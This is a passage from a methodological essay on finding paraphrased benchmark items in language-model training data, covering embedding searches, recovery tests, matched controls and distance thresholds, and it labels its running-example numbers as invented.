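The same uncertainty affects the most important result for nearest-neighbour searches, which is that only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems had a duplicate as their closest match, but 75.9% had at least one among their closest 100. (An appendix gives the second figure as 77.5%.) Checking only the nearest neighbour would therefore have missed the duplicates for more than 60% of the problems that had one among their closest 100. For MBPP, whose tasks are short and common, the nearest neighbour was a duplicate for about 90% of the problems.

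False positives could explain some of the difference for Codeforces. With a false positive rate of 1%, mistakes among the other 99 matches alone would raise the share from 28.4% to about 74%. The true rate may be far lower, since the judges accepted under 1% of the least similar pairs, but the closest 100 are harder to judge. Having people read a random sample of the lower-ranked accepted pairs would help estimate how many are false positives.

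If a test item's duplicate ranks fortieth among its neighbours, the nearest-neighbour distance is still no larger than the distance to the duplicate. But the nearest text may be a harmless problem on the same subject. A reader who checks only that text may conclude that there is no copy, even though the duplicate is further down the list at a similar distance.

For the 200 puzzles, the group should keep the nearest-neighbour distance as its measure but inspect many more matches. At 100 matches per puzzle, there would be 20,000 pairs, too many for most teams to read by hand. The group can have a language model screen the pairs first, as Yang and colleagues did in 2023, then read every pair it accepts and a random sample of those it rejects.

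### What standard cleaning removes

Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published cleaning methods to the duplicates they had found. The search for 50-character strings that OpenAI used for GPT-4 removed the most, but only 6.5% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. GPT-3's 13-gram rule removed 6.1% and 0.1%, Olmo 3's full procedure removed 5.8% and 0.1%, and Anthropic's procedure for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8% and 0.04%. Combined, all the methods they tested removed only 10.9% and 0.6%.

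The methods leave most of the duplicates in this set in place, but these figures don't measure how well the methods work on duplicates in general. Olmo 3's developers had already cleaned some of the data, which may have removed copies that were easy to find by their wording. Every pair in the set also came from an embedding search, so the set contains no duplicates that embeddings missed, and a comparison on these pairs is bound to favour embeddings over n-grams.

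Spiesberger and colleagues also generated their own duplicates for three benchmarks, which avoids this selection. Cosine similarity usually separated the duplicates from other pairs better than 2-gram and 3-gram overlap or two other measures of shared wording.

### Training on duplicates and on similar texts

Missing a paraphrase matters only if training on the paraphrase can raise a model's score. Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can. They trained Llama 2 13B on reworded versions of whole test sets, and its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU. After training on MMLU questions and options in Chinese, the model scored 80.9% on the English test. They made 16 passes through the MMLU training data, which is much more exposure than a few stray copies in a pretraining corpus would give.

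Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends to items without duplicates. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on versions of one half (the seen items), and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote worked reasoning for the training items. In a separate run, they fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate texts in the post-training data whose embeddings were closest to the benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Where there are two figures, the first is for the seen half.

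| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

The semantic duplicates were new stories built on the same logic for MuSR, paraphrased puzzles for ZebraLogic, and reworded tasks with different code for MBPP. The standard errors range from about 1 to 3.5 points, so small differences in the table may be noise.

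On MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning, training on duplicates raised accuracy as much on the unseen half as on the seen half. Accuracy on a related set of detective stories stayed flat. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, because the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related tests. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related tests is weak, since the model scored close to chance on the detective stories throughout. On MBPP, semantic duplicates also raised accuracy on a related programming benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

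The paraphrases barely helped on ZebraLogic, the closest of the three to the 200 new puzzles. When Spiesberger and colleagues also shuffled the clues and swapped categories, for example replacing colours with shapes, accuracy fell to about 28%. They suggest that the combined changes moved the training puzzles too far from the test. But about half of the test puzzles were already in the model's training data, so any comparison between seen and unseen puzzles is hard to interpret.

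Fine-tuning on similar texts that weren't duplicates produced no clear gain on any benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues take this as evidence that duplication matters and similarity of topic alone doesn't. The experiment supports this only for the texts available. For MuSR, the highest cosine similarity in the corpus was about 0.4, so even the closest texts were not much like the test. For ZebraLogic, most of the similar texts were much easier puzzles, and training on them lowered accuracy by 14 points. Neither run shows what would happen with texts very close to the test items but with different solutions.

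They also tested fewer duplicates. In MBPP, about 40% of the texts in the top 0.1% by similarity were duplicates, or roughly 4 in every 10,000 training texts for each problem. To match this rate in MuSR, they put four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries into 10,000 fine-tuning examples. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was higher than after training on clean data, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 points for Qwen3 and 11.4 points for Qwen3.5. Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained on clean data got worse in the second half of training.

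This number of duplicates per item is realistic for a benchmark of short, common programming tasks, but less clearly so for a set of new puzzles or for MuSR, which had no duplicates in the data searched. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, the duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. The experiment shows that a few copies of each item can matter in late training, but not how much difference the same copies would make among trillions of pretraining tokens.

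### A recovery test

A team can check how well its search works by testing it on duplicates whose sources are already known. The test needs texts from the reference corpus, altered versions of them, and the same search program that the team will use on its test items.

First, the team draws perhaps 100 puzzles at random from the training data. The sample should include puzzles from every training stage, because a puzzle inside a long web page is harder to find than one stored as a separate post-training entry. Choosing puzzles from an earlier embedding search would favour embeddings, for the same reason that the duplicates found in Olmo 3 do.

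The team then makes four versions of each puzzle:

1. An exact copy.
2. A paraphrase that keeps the names, values and logic unchanged.
3. A translation into another language.
4. A copy with different numbers or names.

Spiesberger and colleagues published prompts that a team could adapt for the second and fourth versions. Their paraphrasing prompt has a model reword the task and every clue but keep all the names and values. For substitutions, one prompt has a model list one-to-one replacements, and another has it apply them to the puzzle. Models make mistakes in these rewrites, so a program should solve each new puzzle and check that it has the expected answer.

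Yang and colleagues used a different procedure, which would not work for this test. They had a model reword an item repeatedly until the detector, such as an n-gram search, no longer flagged it. This is a good way to show that n-gram searches can fail. But an n-gram search would miss every resulting paraphrase by construction, so these paraphrases can't show how often it misses ordinary ones.

Next, the team searches for every version as if it were a new test item. For each one, it records the longest match, the nearest-neighbour distance, and the coverage at several values of N. It also records whether the longest match comes from the original puzzle, and where the original ranks among the nearest neighbours. If the corpus contains several copies of the original, finding any of them counts as finding the original.

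The table shows what the group might find with 100 training puzzles. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Longest match comes from the original | Original is the nearest neighbour | Original is among the nearest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Paraphrase | 9 | 71 | 94 |
| Translation | 0 | 48 | 80 |
| Numbers or names changed | 62 | 55 | 88 |

In this example, the n-gram search would be nearly useless for paraphrases, and reading only the nearest neighbour would miss 29 of them. The group should also count the puzzles that neither method recovers, because combining the methods helps little if they miss the same puzzles. With 100 puzzles, a recovery rate of 71% has a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 79%.

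The recovery rate helps the group interpret an empty search result. Suppose that 10 of the 200 new puzzles have a paraphrase in the searched data, and that the search has an independent 94% chance of finding each one. It would almost certainly find some of them, but the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.94^10, or 46%. If the search found nothing, the group could be confident that paraphrases aren't common in the set, but much less confident about any single puzzle. If the group searched only a sample of the corpus, it would also have to allow for duplicates outside the sample.

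A search may find a paraphrase's original as its nearest neighbour and still not flag the paraphrase, because the distance between them is ordinary for new puzzles. The recorded distances can later help in choosing a cut-off. Unrelated puzzles also have to go through the same search, because a rule that flagged everything would catch every duplicate.

The group also needs to decide before the test whether the fourth version counts as a duplicate. If changing the numbers changes the answer, the puzzle is no longer a copy in the narrow sense. It would still count as a duplicate under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition if learning to solve one version is enough to solve the other. The group should report this version separately so that readers who use a narrower definition can leave it out.

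Planted duplicates are probably easier to find than natural ones. The most common kind of duplicate in Olmo 3's data was a different problem with the same algorithm, which a prompt for paraphrases never produces. The group can make a harder fifth version by replacing the categories, shuffling the clues and then rewording the whole puzzle. If the search finds few of these, an empty result would be weak evidence that the training data contains no puzzles with the same logic.

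## Building matched controls

Suppose the median distance from the group's 200 new puzzles to their nearest neighbours in the training data is 0.38. All figures in this example are invented. This distance alone doesn't show whether the puzzles are unusually far away, because each embedding model has its own scale.

Text length also affects embedding similarity. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports an experiment that cut the same 20,000 comments to various lengths, from their first 10 words to their first 150. Under the embedding model BGE, the average similarity within the collection rose from 0.452 at 10 words to 0.612 at 150. That increase of 0.16 is nearly as large as the 0.18 gap between the new puzzles and a typical held-out puzzle (0.20). The 0.16 is a change in the average over all pairs, so the effect on nearest neighbours could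 be smaller or larger.

Longer comments had embeddings closer to the collection's average direction. Subtracting the average embedding did not make similarity independent of length in another model, DeBERTa, where it was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. It seems safer to compare texts of equal length than to correct for length afterwards.

### A scale with two anchors

The group can interpret 0.38 by measuring other texts in exactly the same way. It needs a near anchor, the typical distance for ordinary text from the same source as the training data, and a far anchor, the typical distance for text that has little in common with that data. The position of the test set between them is

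position = (*d*_test − *d*_near) / (*d*_far − *d*_near).

The near anchor is the calibration set, and the far anchor is strings of random tokens. There is also a scrambled control, made by shuffling the words of each new puzzle.

| Texts | Median nearest-neighbour distance | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration puzzles | 0.20 | 0% |
| New puzzles | 0.38 | 36% |
| Scrambled new puzzles | 0.45 | 50% |
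| Random tokens | 0.70 | 100% |

The new puzzles lie 0.18/0.50, or 36%, of the way from the near anchor to the far one. This doesn't mean that 36% of the puzzles are new or that each puzzle is 36% new. If the scrambled puzzles were the far anchor, the position would be 0.18/0.25, or 72%, so readers can't interpret the percentage unless the group names both anchors.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) uses a similar scale to study how much word order matters in the reasoning that a model writes out before answering. Performance with the words of the reasoning shuffled counts as 0, and performance with only its sentences shuffled counts as 1, so a value of 1 does not mean that performance matches what the model achieves with the original reasoning.

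The position stays the same if another embedding model only shifts or stretches all the distances equally. Real models differ in more complicated ways, and even changing the distance formula can change the position. For example, using straight-line distance rather than cosine distance would put the new puzzles at about 43% instead of 36%. The group should therefore keep the formula fixed, along with the anchors.

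Medians also hide the spread, so the position would be 36% in both of these cases. If the calibration distances run from 0.10 to 0.30, a new puzzle at 0.38 is farther out than all of them, but if they run from 0.05 to 0.60, many ordinary puzzles are just as far away.

### What ordinary text looks like

The 999 calibration puzzles are the natural near anchor. If the developers had held nothing out, the group could draw puzzles from the training data and find each one's nearest neighbour in the rest of that data. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) does this for a classifier that uses distance to its training examples to estimate how reliable its predictions are.

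In a pretraining corpus, the search should skip the puzzle, every exact copy of it, and the whole source document, because the training mix may repeat a page several times and the next chunk of the same page may overlap with the puzzle. Reworded copies are harder to handle, because skipping them raises the near anchor and makes the new puzzles look more ordinary, while keeping them does the opposite. Whichever rule the group chooses, it should apply the same rule to copies of the calibration puzzles.

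In *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity*, Davydov and colleagues measured the novelty of text from the SmolLM models. They used human-written text in place of a calibration set from the developers, which they did not have. For open-ended writing, they took 1,210 Reddit and scientific documents from Dolma, which is not among the SmolLM training sets. In one condition, they gave a model 1,000 tokens of a document to continue, so that each continuation had a human counterpart with the same beginning.

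They argue that text absent from the corpus should in theory show no similarity signal, but they found systematic trends in its scores, which they attribute to the redundancy of language and biases in the retrieval pipeline. They conclude that the raw scores cannot be interpreted in absolute terms. They are also too confident that the human text is absent, because a web page in the corpus could reproduce a paper or post from Dolma.

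To correct for these trends, Davydov and colleagues divide each score by the median for human text of the same kind and length:

calibrated score = raw similarity / median raw similarity of the human text.

A score of 1 means the text is as close to the corpus as typical human text, and lower scores mean more novelty. For the TruthfulQA question about what happens if you swallow gum, one model's short answer scored 4.88, and a longer answer from the model's instruction-tuned version scored 0.51.

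The median depends on which human texts the researchers choose. TruthfulQA lists several approved answers to each question, so Davydov and colleagues could repeat the analysis with a different set of human answers. Most of their conclusions held, including that instruction-tuned models were more novel than their base models and that smaller base models were more novel than larger ones. But one comparison between instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models reversed. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was less novel than the 360-million-parameter model with the original answers and more novel with the alternative ones, though the gap was smaller. Both baselines were reasonable human answers to the same questions, so a result that holds with only one of them is weak. The group could run the same check by splitting its calibration puzzles by website or author and computing the position with each part as the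 near anchor.

Another drawback of dividing by a single baseline is that the result depends on whether the group uses distances or similarities. The new puzzles are 1.9 times as far from the training data as the calibration puzzles (0.38/0.20), but they are also 78% as similar to it (0.62/0.80), which sounds like a much smaller difference. The two-anchor position is 36% with either measure.

### What each control keeps

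A control is informative when it shares everything with the test items except the property under study. The table lists five common ones.

| Control | Keeps | Destroys or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Length in tokens | Vocabulary, grammar, word order and meaning |
| Shuffled characters | Length in characters and the count of each letter | Words, n-grams and meaning |
| Shuffled words | Vocabulary, word frequencies and length | Word order, longer n-grams and most of the meaning |
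| Newly composed prose | Grammar, coherence and roughly the length | Topic, format and often style |
| Held-out human text | The source, style and usual topics of the training data | The particular content |

"Random tokens" can mean several things. Drawing them evenly from a tokenizer's whole vocabulary gives mostly rare fragments, many from other languages or from code. Drawing them from the words of the new puzzles instead gives something close to a scrambled control. The two versions can lie at quite different distances from the corpus, so the group needs to say which one it used.

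Random text is most useful for separating the effect of length from the effect of content. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, used it to study why worked examples in a prompt help some models and not others. He measured how far the examples moved a model's internal vector for a question, by cosine distance. Prompts with examples were 5 to 8 times as long as prompts without them, so he also measured the shift when random text of the same length replaced the examples, and subtracted it:

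content effect = shift with examples − shift with random text.

The total shifts for Llama 3.3 70B and Falcon3 7B were almost the same, at 0.319 and 0.327. Random text alone shifted the first model by 0.252 and the second by only 0.103, and subtracting these amounts leaves content effects of 0.067 and 0.224. The subtraction also changed the main result. The total shift hardly predicted how much a model gained from the examples (a correlation of 0.20 across ten models), while the content effect had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the gain. The rank correlation falls to 0.50 without one influential model.

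The abstract attributes 40% to 79% of the shift to length, but the paper's figures for individual models range from about 11% to 79%. Ovcharov acknowledges that random text differs from real examples in its mixture of tokens and its syntax as well as its content, so the part he attributes to length may include the effect of gibberish. He suggests shuffled examples as a further control, which would keep the tokens the same.

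Shuffling characters can be mild or severe, and *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) describes a version of each. The mild version keeps the first and last letters of each word and sorts the rest, so "parrot" becomes "paorrt". The severe version sorts all the letters, which gives "aoprrt". A tokenizer usually splits such strings into more pieces than ordinary words, so an 80-token puzzle may become much longer. A distance from character-shuffled text can then reflect the extra length as well as the loss of the words.

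### Shuffled words and n-grams

Shuffling a puzzle's words breaks up almost all of its long n-grams. If the puzzle has 60 different words, a random shuffle leaves, on average, about one of the original pairs of neighbouring words together and in order. The expected number of original five-word runs that survive is 56/(60 × 59 × 58 × 57), or about 5 in a million. Repeated words such as "the" raise these numbers a little, and a shuffle can create a common phrase by accident, but coverage at N = 5 or more should be close to zero. If it isn't, the search program probably has a fault.

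A scrambled puzzle has low coverage by construction, so we cannot conclude anything from finding that the new puzzles have higher coverage than their scrambled versions. Scrambled puzzles are a useful control for embedding distance, because the outcome there is not obvious in advance.

The group also has to decide whether to shuffle the text before or after tokenizing it. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) points out that shuffling before keeps every word whole, while shuffling after scatters the pieces of longer words. The second method destroys part of the vocabulary that the control is supposed to keep.

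Partially shuffled text can serve as a control between intact and fully shuffled text. One method cuts the text into blocks of a few words and shuffles the blocks, which preserves the short n-grams inside each block. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) uses another method, which draws each new order with probability proportional to exp(−θ*d*), where *d* is its distance from the original order. At θ = 0 every order is equally likely, and as θ grows the words stay closer to their original places. The group could shuffle its calibration puzzles by increasing amounts to see how much shuffling raises their median distance from 0.20 to 0.38. If a light shuffle were enough, 0.38 would be weaker evidence of new content.

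### How far shuffling moves an embedding

The measured distance depends heavily on the embedding model. In the extreme case, the model averages fixed word vectors and ignores word order, so any reordering of the same words gets an identical vector, as *Iterated Integrals as Lexical Fingerprints* (2026) notes. A scrambled puzzle would then be exactly as far from the training data as the original.

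Models that process words in context can represent word order, but older ones often made little use of it. *Out of Order* (2020) tested models trained to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Shuffling the words of one question left more than 83% of the models' correct answers unchanged. Models trained to score the similarity of two sentences gave shuffled pairs a similar range of scores to real pairs. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) also reports that five sentence-embedding models captured word order poorly.

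*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) measures the effect in steps by shuffling blocks of eight, four, two and one words. The table gives the cosine between the embeddings of the original and shuffled texts.

| Embedding | Blocks of eight words shuffled | All words shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| T5, words read in context | 0.906 | 0.729 |
| BERT, words read in context | 0.890 | 0.724 |
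| T5, separate token vectors averaged | about 0.90 | about 0.90 |

A cosine of 0.72 or 0.73 after a complete shuffle also needs a baseline before it can be called high. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* found an average cosine of 0.924 between random pairs of comments under DeBERTa, and on a scale like that, two texts with a cosine of 0.73 would be very far apart. The shuffle figures do show that order affects the contextual embeddings more than the averaged token vectors.

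Recent studies suggest that word order affects larger models more. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures how closely pairs of models align in which sentences they represent as similar. Alignment was 0.47 when both models were given the same sentences, 0.44 when one was given paraphrases, and 0.22 when one was given scrambled sentences. In the models' first layer, however, scrambled sentences aligned better than paraphrases, so an embedding from an early layer would be a poor choice for telling a scrambled puzzle from a sensible one.

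*ReverseEOL* (2026) compares whole sets of embeddings from models built like chatbots. The similarity between embeddings of normal text and embeddings of shuffled or reversed text was only 0.67 to 0.71, compared with more than 0.90 when the researchers changed only the prompt around the text. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) finds that reordering the words of a query reduced the search performance of an older model, Contriever, by about 3% on one dataset and reduced that of several newer models more. The difference between Contriever and the newer models was smaller and less consistent on two other datasets.

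None of these studies measures what the group needs, the distance from scrambled text to its nearest neighbour in a corpus. The cosine similarity between the scrambled and original text is a poor substitute. If a puzzle lies at a cosine distance of 0.38 from its nearest neighbour and has a cosine similarity of 0.73 with its scrambled version, the scrambled version could lie anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.08 from its own nearest neighbour. The group therefore has to run the full search on the scrambled puzzles.

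### The control set can make the result

Controls can also create a difference that has nothing to do with the training data. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) studied tests that use a model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity) to infer whether a sentence was in its training data. The study used OLMo 2 and counted exact copies of each sentence with an infini-gram index of the model's pretraining corpus.

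In one experiment, Nik Khah compared 12 famous lines from literature and history, such as the openings of well-known novels, with two sets of controls. The famous lines had a median of 1,192 copies. The first control set contained the same lines with a word or two changed. The second contained ordinary modern sentences of similar length, which he wrote for the study. He reported the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen famous line has a lower loss than a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and an AUC of 1 means that every famous line has a lower loss than every control.

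| Controls for the same 12 famous lines | Median perplexity of the controls | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited lines | 15 | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.98 |
| Newly composed sentences | 36 | 0.94 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

The famous lines had a median perplexity of about 7. Both comparisons used the same model and the same famous lines, so the increase in AUC from 0.83 to 0.94 comes from the controls. The new sentences are absent from the corpus, but they also differ from the famous lines in style, and the edited lines keep most of a famous line's wording. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences. It is also very small, and the intervals overlap. These results are for a model with 1 billion parameters. With 13 billion, both sets of controls gave an AUC of 1.

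Edited lines are also a flawed control, even though they seem stricter. The original can have a lower loss because the author's word fits better than the substitute, even if the model hasn't memorized the sentence. In a separate set of 92 less famous sentences from six novels, Nik Khah replaced one word in each with a near-synonym. The original had the lower loss in at least 92% of pairs at every model size, by a median of about 0.4 per token, which makes each original token about 1.5 times as probable on average. If memory explained this gap, it should grow with the number of copies in the training data, but in the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters it was about the same for sentences with one copy as for those with hundreds.

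If the group makes a control by altering puzzles, the control may therefore differ from real puzzles because of the alteration. For example, if a language model rewrites the calibration puzzles, they may all acquire that model's phrasing, which could move them towards or away from the training data. The group should put some of the new puzzles through the same rewriting as the controls so that it can measure the effect.

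Nik Khah also took two precautions that the group should copy for any control it believes is absent from the training data. He searched the corpus for every edited line, found that two of the 12 were real variants that people had written, and removed them from the controls. He began every batch of searches with a sentence he knew was in the corpus, because a search returns nothing both when a sentence is missing and when the index is broken.

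### Why nonsense sets a weak standard

Random tokens are a convenient choice for the far end of the distance scale because anyone can generate them, but they are far from the training data mainly because they make no sense. If they mark 100%, even a very original puzzle is unlikely to score close to that as long as it makes sense. A low percentage therefore doesn't show that the puzzles are familiar, and a high one could mean that something is wrong with them.

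Davydov and colleagues had the same problem when measuring model-written text, because nonsense counts as "novel" under their definition. For the mathematics and TruthfulQA benchmarks, they kept only correct answers. Open-ended text has no correct answer, so they read 50 outputs from each of four SmolLM2 models and removed those that seemed incoherent, between 0% and 16% per model. Removing these outputs didn't change the trends.

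Shuffled documents are better suited to testing whether a classifier refuses inputs it should not answer. Schmaltz used them this way with a classifier of movie reviews, shuffling the reviews in the test set and a set of social media posts. The shuffled texts keep the words that carry sentiment, which can lead a classifier to answer. They also guard against contamination, because the language model underlying the classifier is unlikely to have seen their long word sequences in training. Schmaltz reports that his method reliably rejected the difficult cases, while the existing methods he tested generally did poorly.

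But the method rejected real text even without shuffling. With the small language model Phi-3.5, its strictest form accepted about 68% of the ordinary movie reviews and under 2% of the unshuffled social media posts. The method uses the classifier's predictions as well as distance, so these percentages don't measure distance alone. They still suggest that sensible text from another genre can serve as a far anchor, and it is a fairer one than nonsense.

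The group could get an even closer match by keeping the puzzles and changing the corpus. It would measure the calibration puzzles again, this time ignoring every logic puzzle in the training data, to see how far an ordinary puzzle lies from a corpus that contains no puzzles. If the median distance rose from 0.20 to 0.50, the new puzzles at 0.38 would be 60% of the way from the distance of an ordinary puzzle to the distance expected if the model had never seen a puzzle. This far anchor uses coherent text with exactly the same length, format and vocabulary as the near one. However, the group would have to recognise every puzzle in the corpus, and any it missed would make the far anchor's distance too small.

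Scrambled puzzles can still help show how much of the extra distance comes from vocabulary. Suppose the group scrambles both sets and finds a median distance of 0.30 for the calibration puzzles and 0.45 for the new ones. That gap of 0.15 is nearly as large as the gap of 0.18 between the intact sets. Word order can't explain a difference between two sets of jumbled words, so much of the extra distance probably comes from the new puzzles' unusual words. The new puzzles might be old ones retold with lighthouse keepers and barometers. If the gap between the scrambled sets were close to zero, the way the new puzzles combine their words would be a better explanation.

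### Matching length, format and word frequency

The calibration puzzles are a fair comparison only if they resemble the new puzzles in the surface properties that affect distance. To match length, the group can sort both sets into bands, such as 60 to 69 tokens and 70 to 79 tokens, then draw calibration puzzles from each band in the same proportions as the new puzzles. Cutting long puzzles down to 80 tokens is a poor alternative because it removes the last clues or the question. The group should check that the controls have the right length after tokenization, particularly if their characters have been shuffled.

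Matching format means giving both sets the same layout. If the clues are numbered in the new puzzles but run together in a paragraph in the calibration puzzles, a program can convert one layout to the other.

For word frequency, the group can count how often each word occurs in the reference corpus and average the logarithms:

frequency score = (1/*L*) Σ log(1 + *c*(*w*ᵢ)),

where *L* is the number of words in the puzzle and *c*(*w*ᵢ) is the count of its *i*-th word. Adding 1 keeps the score defined when a puzzle contains an invented name that never occurs in the corpus. The group can then pair each new puzzle with calibration puzzles of similar length and score, and report how many new puzzles have no adequate partner.

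If rare words are part of what makes the puzzles new, controls with equally rare words will hide some of that novelty. Matching on topic can have the same effect. Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, compared stories that different models wrote from the same prompt with stories they wrote from similar prompts. For each prompt, he chose the three other prompts with the most similar embeddings. Stories from the same prompt were on average about 41% closer to each other than stories from the similar prompts. He stresses that this figure is relative to the controls he selected. Controls on unrelated subjects would presumably have given a larger figure. The group should match length and format in every comparison, then report the results with and without matching on word frequency.

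The group can check the match by training a classifier to tell new puzzles from calibration puzzles using only length, frequency score and punctuation. If the classifier does much better than chance on puzzles it hasn't seen, the sets still differ in ways that have nothing to do with content. The method comes from He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*. They wanted to know whether a model's output weights contain information about word categories, such as nouns for animals, or only about properties such as a word's frequency and length, so they trained a simple classifier on those properties alone to see how much the properties could explain.

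He et al. also shuffled the category labels among words with similar properties. The group can do the same with the labels "new" and "calibration", swapping them only among puzzles of similar length and frequency score, and recompute the difference between the medians after each shuffle. If the shuffled differences are often as large as the real 0.18, length and word frequency may be enough to explain it. If they stay near zero, the group can look for the cause in the puzzles' content.

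## Setting the threshold

The position of the new puzzles between two controls describes the set as a whole. To classify individual puzzles, the group needs a cut-off distance from the training data, beyond which a puzzle counts as out-of-distribution. Wherever it sets the cut-off, some ordinary puzzles will probably lie beyond it and some unusual ones will fall short.

### Four kinds of cut-off

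The group could use a percentile of the calibration distances, a fixed number, a point chosen from pairs that people have labelled, or a position between two controls. These can give very different results. The table applies one of each to the running example, using invented numbers.

| Rule | Cut-off distance | Calibration puzzles beyond it (of 999) | New puzzles beyond it (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
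| 95th percentile of calibration distances | 0.34 | 49 | 130 |
| Cosine similarity below 0.8 | 0.20 | 499 | 196 |
| Few duplicates among labelled pairs | 0.30 | 90 | 155 |
| Halfway from calibration puzzles to random tokens | 0.45 | 9 | 44 |

The percentile rule was already customary in 2022, when Sun and colleagues applied it to nearest-neighbour distances between images. They set the threshold so that a high fraction of ordinary images, such as 95%, would pass. The rule needs no examples of unusual data, which is useful when nobody knows what such data will look like. A 95% threshold also fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%, whatever the scale of the embedding model's distances.

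The rule doesn't control how many unusual items pass as ordinary. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tested their best version on images from other collections. With the cut-off set to pass 95% of ordinary images, 1.8% of the images from one collection of scenes also passed, but 23% of those from another did. So did 39% of the images from CIFAR-100, which is closely related to CIFAR-10 but has different categories.

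The error rate can be much higher for text. Hofmann and colleagues used a model trained to summarise BBC news articles and measured what percentage of texts from other sources passed as ordinary at the same 95% setting. The table gives the results for nearest-neighbour distance, computed from embeddings of either the input text or the model's output.

| Source of the texts | Input embeddings | Output embeddings |
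|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 99.4 | 73.4 |
| Newsroom, a collection of news articles | 88.5 | 54.3 |
| Reddit posts | 51.3 | 17.3 |
| SAMSum, a set of chat conversations | 3.1 | 11.0 |

With input embeddings, the rule flagged only 0.6% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, although it flags 5% of the BBC articles by design. Hofmann and colleagues argue that averaging a text's token embeddings hides the details that distinguish such sources. Their method, which keeps more of those details, flagged 87.1% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles. A different percentile would not have helped the input embeddings, because the distances barely separated the two sources. If few of the new puzzles lie beyond the cut-off, the embeddings may not capture what is new about them.

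### Fixed numbers

Anyone can apply a fixed cut-off, such as a cosine similarity of 0.8, without a calibration set. Researchers who use the same embedding model on the same kind of text can compare their results directly. But the number has no meaning outside that model, because each embedding model has its own scale. In the running example, the median calibration puzzle has a similarity of 0.8 to its nearest neighbour, so a rule that treats everything below 0.8 as novel would label half of the ordinary puzzles as novel.

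Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, used 0.8 as the near-duplicate threshold for each of four measures. They wanted to check that the 110 test questions for their system, which takes notes from chess videos, did not repeat the material it had learned from. They compared each test question with 174 training questions and 2,564 chunks of subtitles, and no pair reached 0.8 on any measure.

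| Measure | Average highest similarity to a training question | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Shared two-word sequences | 0.295 | 0.452 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.389 | 0.468 |
| Cosine of weighted word counts | 0.210 | 0.288 |
| Cosine after compressing those counts to 128 dimensions | 0.419 | 0.574 |

A score of 0.8 is far more extreme on the third measure than on the fourth, so the four zeros are not equally informative. The Jaccard result for the subtitles is almost uninformative, because a threshold of 0.8 can't detect a short question inside a long chunk. Jaccard similarity is the number of different words two texts share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. To take invented numbers, if a question has 30 different words and a subtitle chunk containing the whole question has 120, their similarity is only 30/120, or 0.25.

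Zhao and colleagues claim only to have ruled out trivial copying of wording. They acknowledge that the topics are moderately similar, since all the videos cover the same 12 chess openings. Their claim is fair for the training questions, which resemble the test questions in form, but the comparison doesn't cover the pretraining data of the language models that answered the questions.

Labels such as "low" and "high" can make fixed similarity cutoffs look more informative than they are. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts in one dataset and tested them on others. To check that the datasets differed, they found each test prompt's highest Jaccard similarity to any training prompt. They called similarity low below 0.3, moderate from 0.3 up to 0.7, and high at 0.7 or above. Two prompts with equal numbers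 of distinct words share 46% of those words at a Jaccard similarity of 0.3, so prompts just below the cutoff for "low" can still share much of their wording.

Islam and Surdeanu report that most test prompts fall in the low band. In five of their six pairings of different datasets, that band contains between 79% and 99% of the prompts. The exception is the AEGIS 2.0 test set compared with the WildGuardMix training set, where 58% of the prompts are low, 31% moderate and 11% high. In that pairing, 10.2% of the test prompts scored 0.9 or more, and 8.8% still did when the comparison used pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words. These prompts are probably copies or very light edits of training prompts, which may have entered WildGuardMix through the public collections it merges. Saying that most prompts are low is accurate but omits the tenth of the test set that a classifier may have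 seen in training. A report should therefore always give the number of prompts above a duplicate threshold alongside the share in the lowest band.

### Labelled pairs and controls

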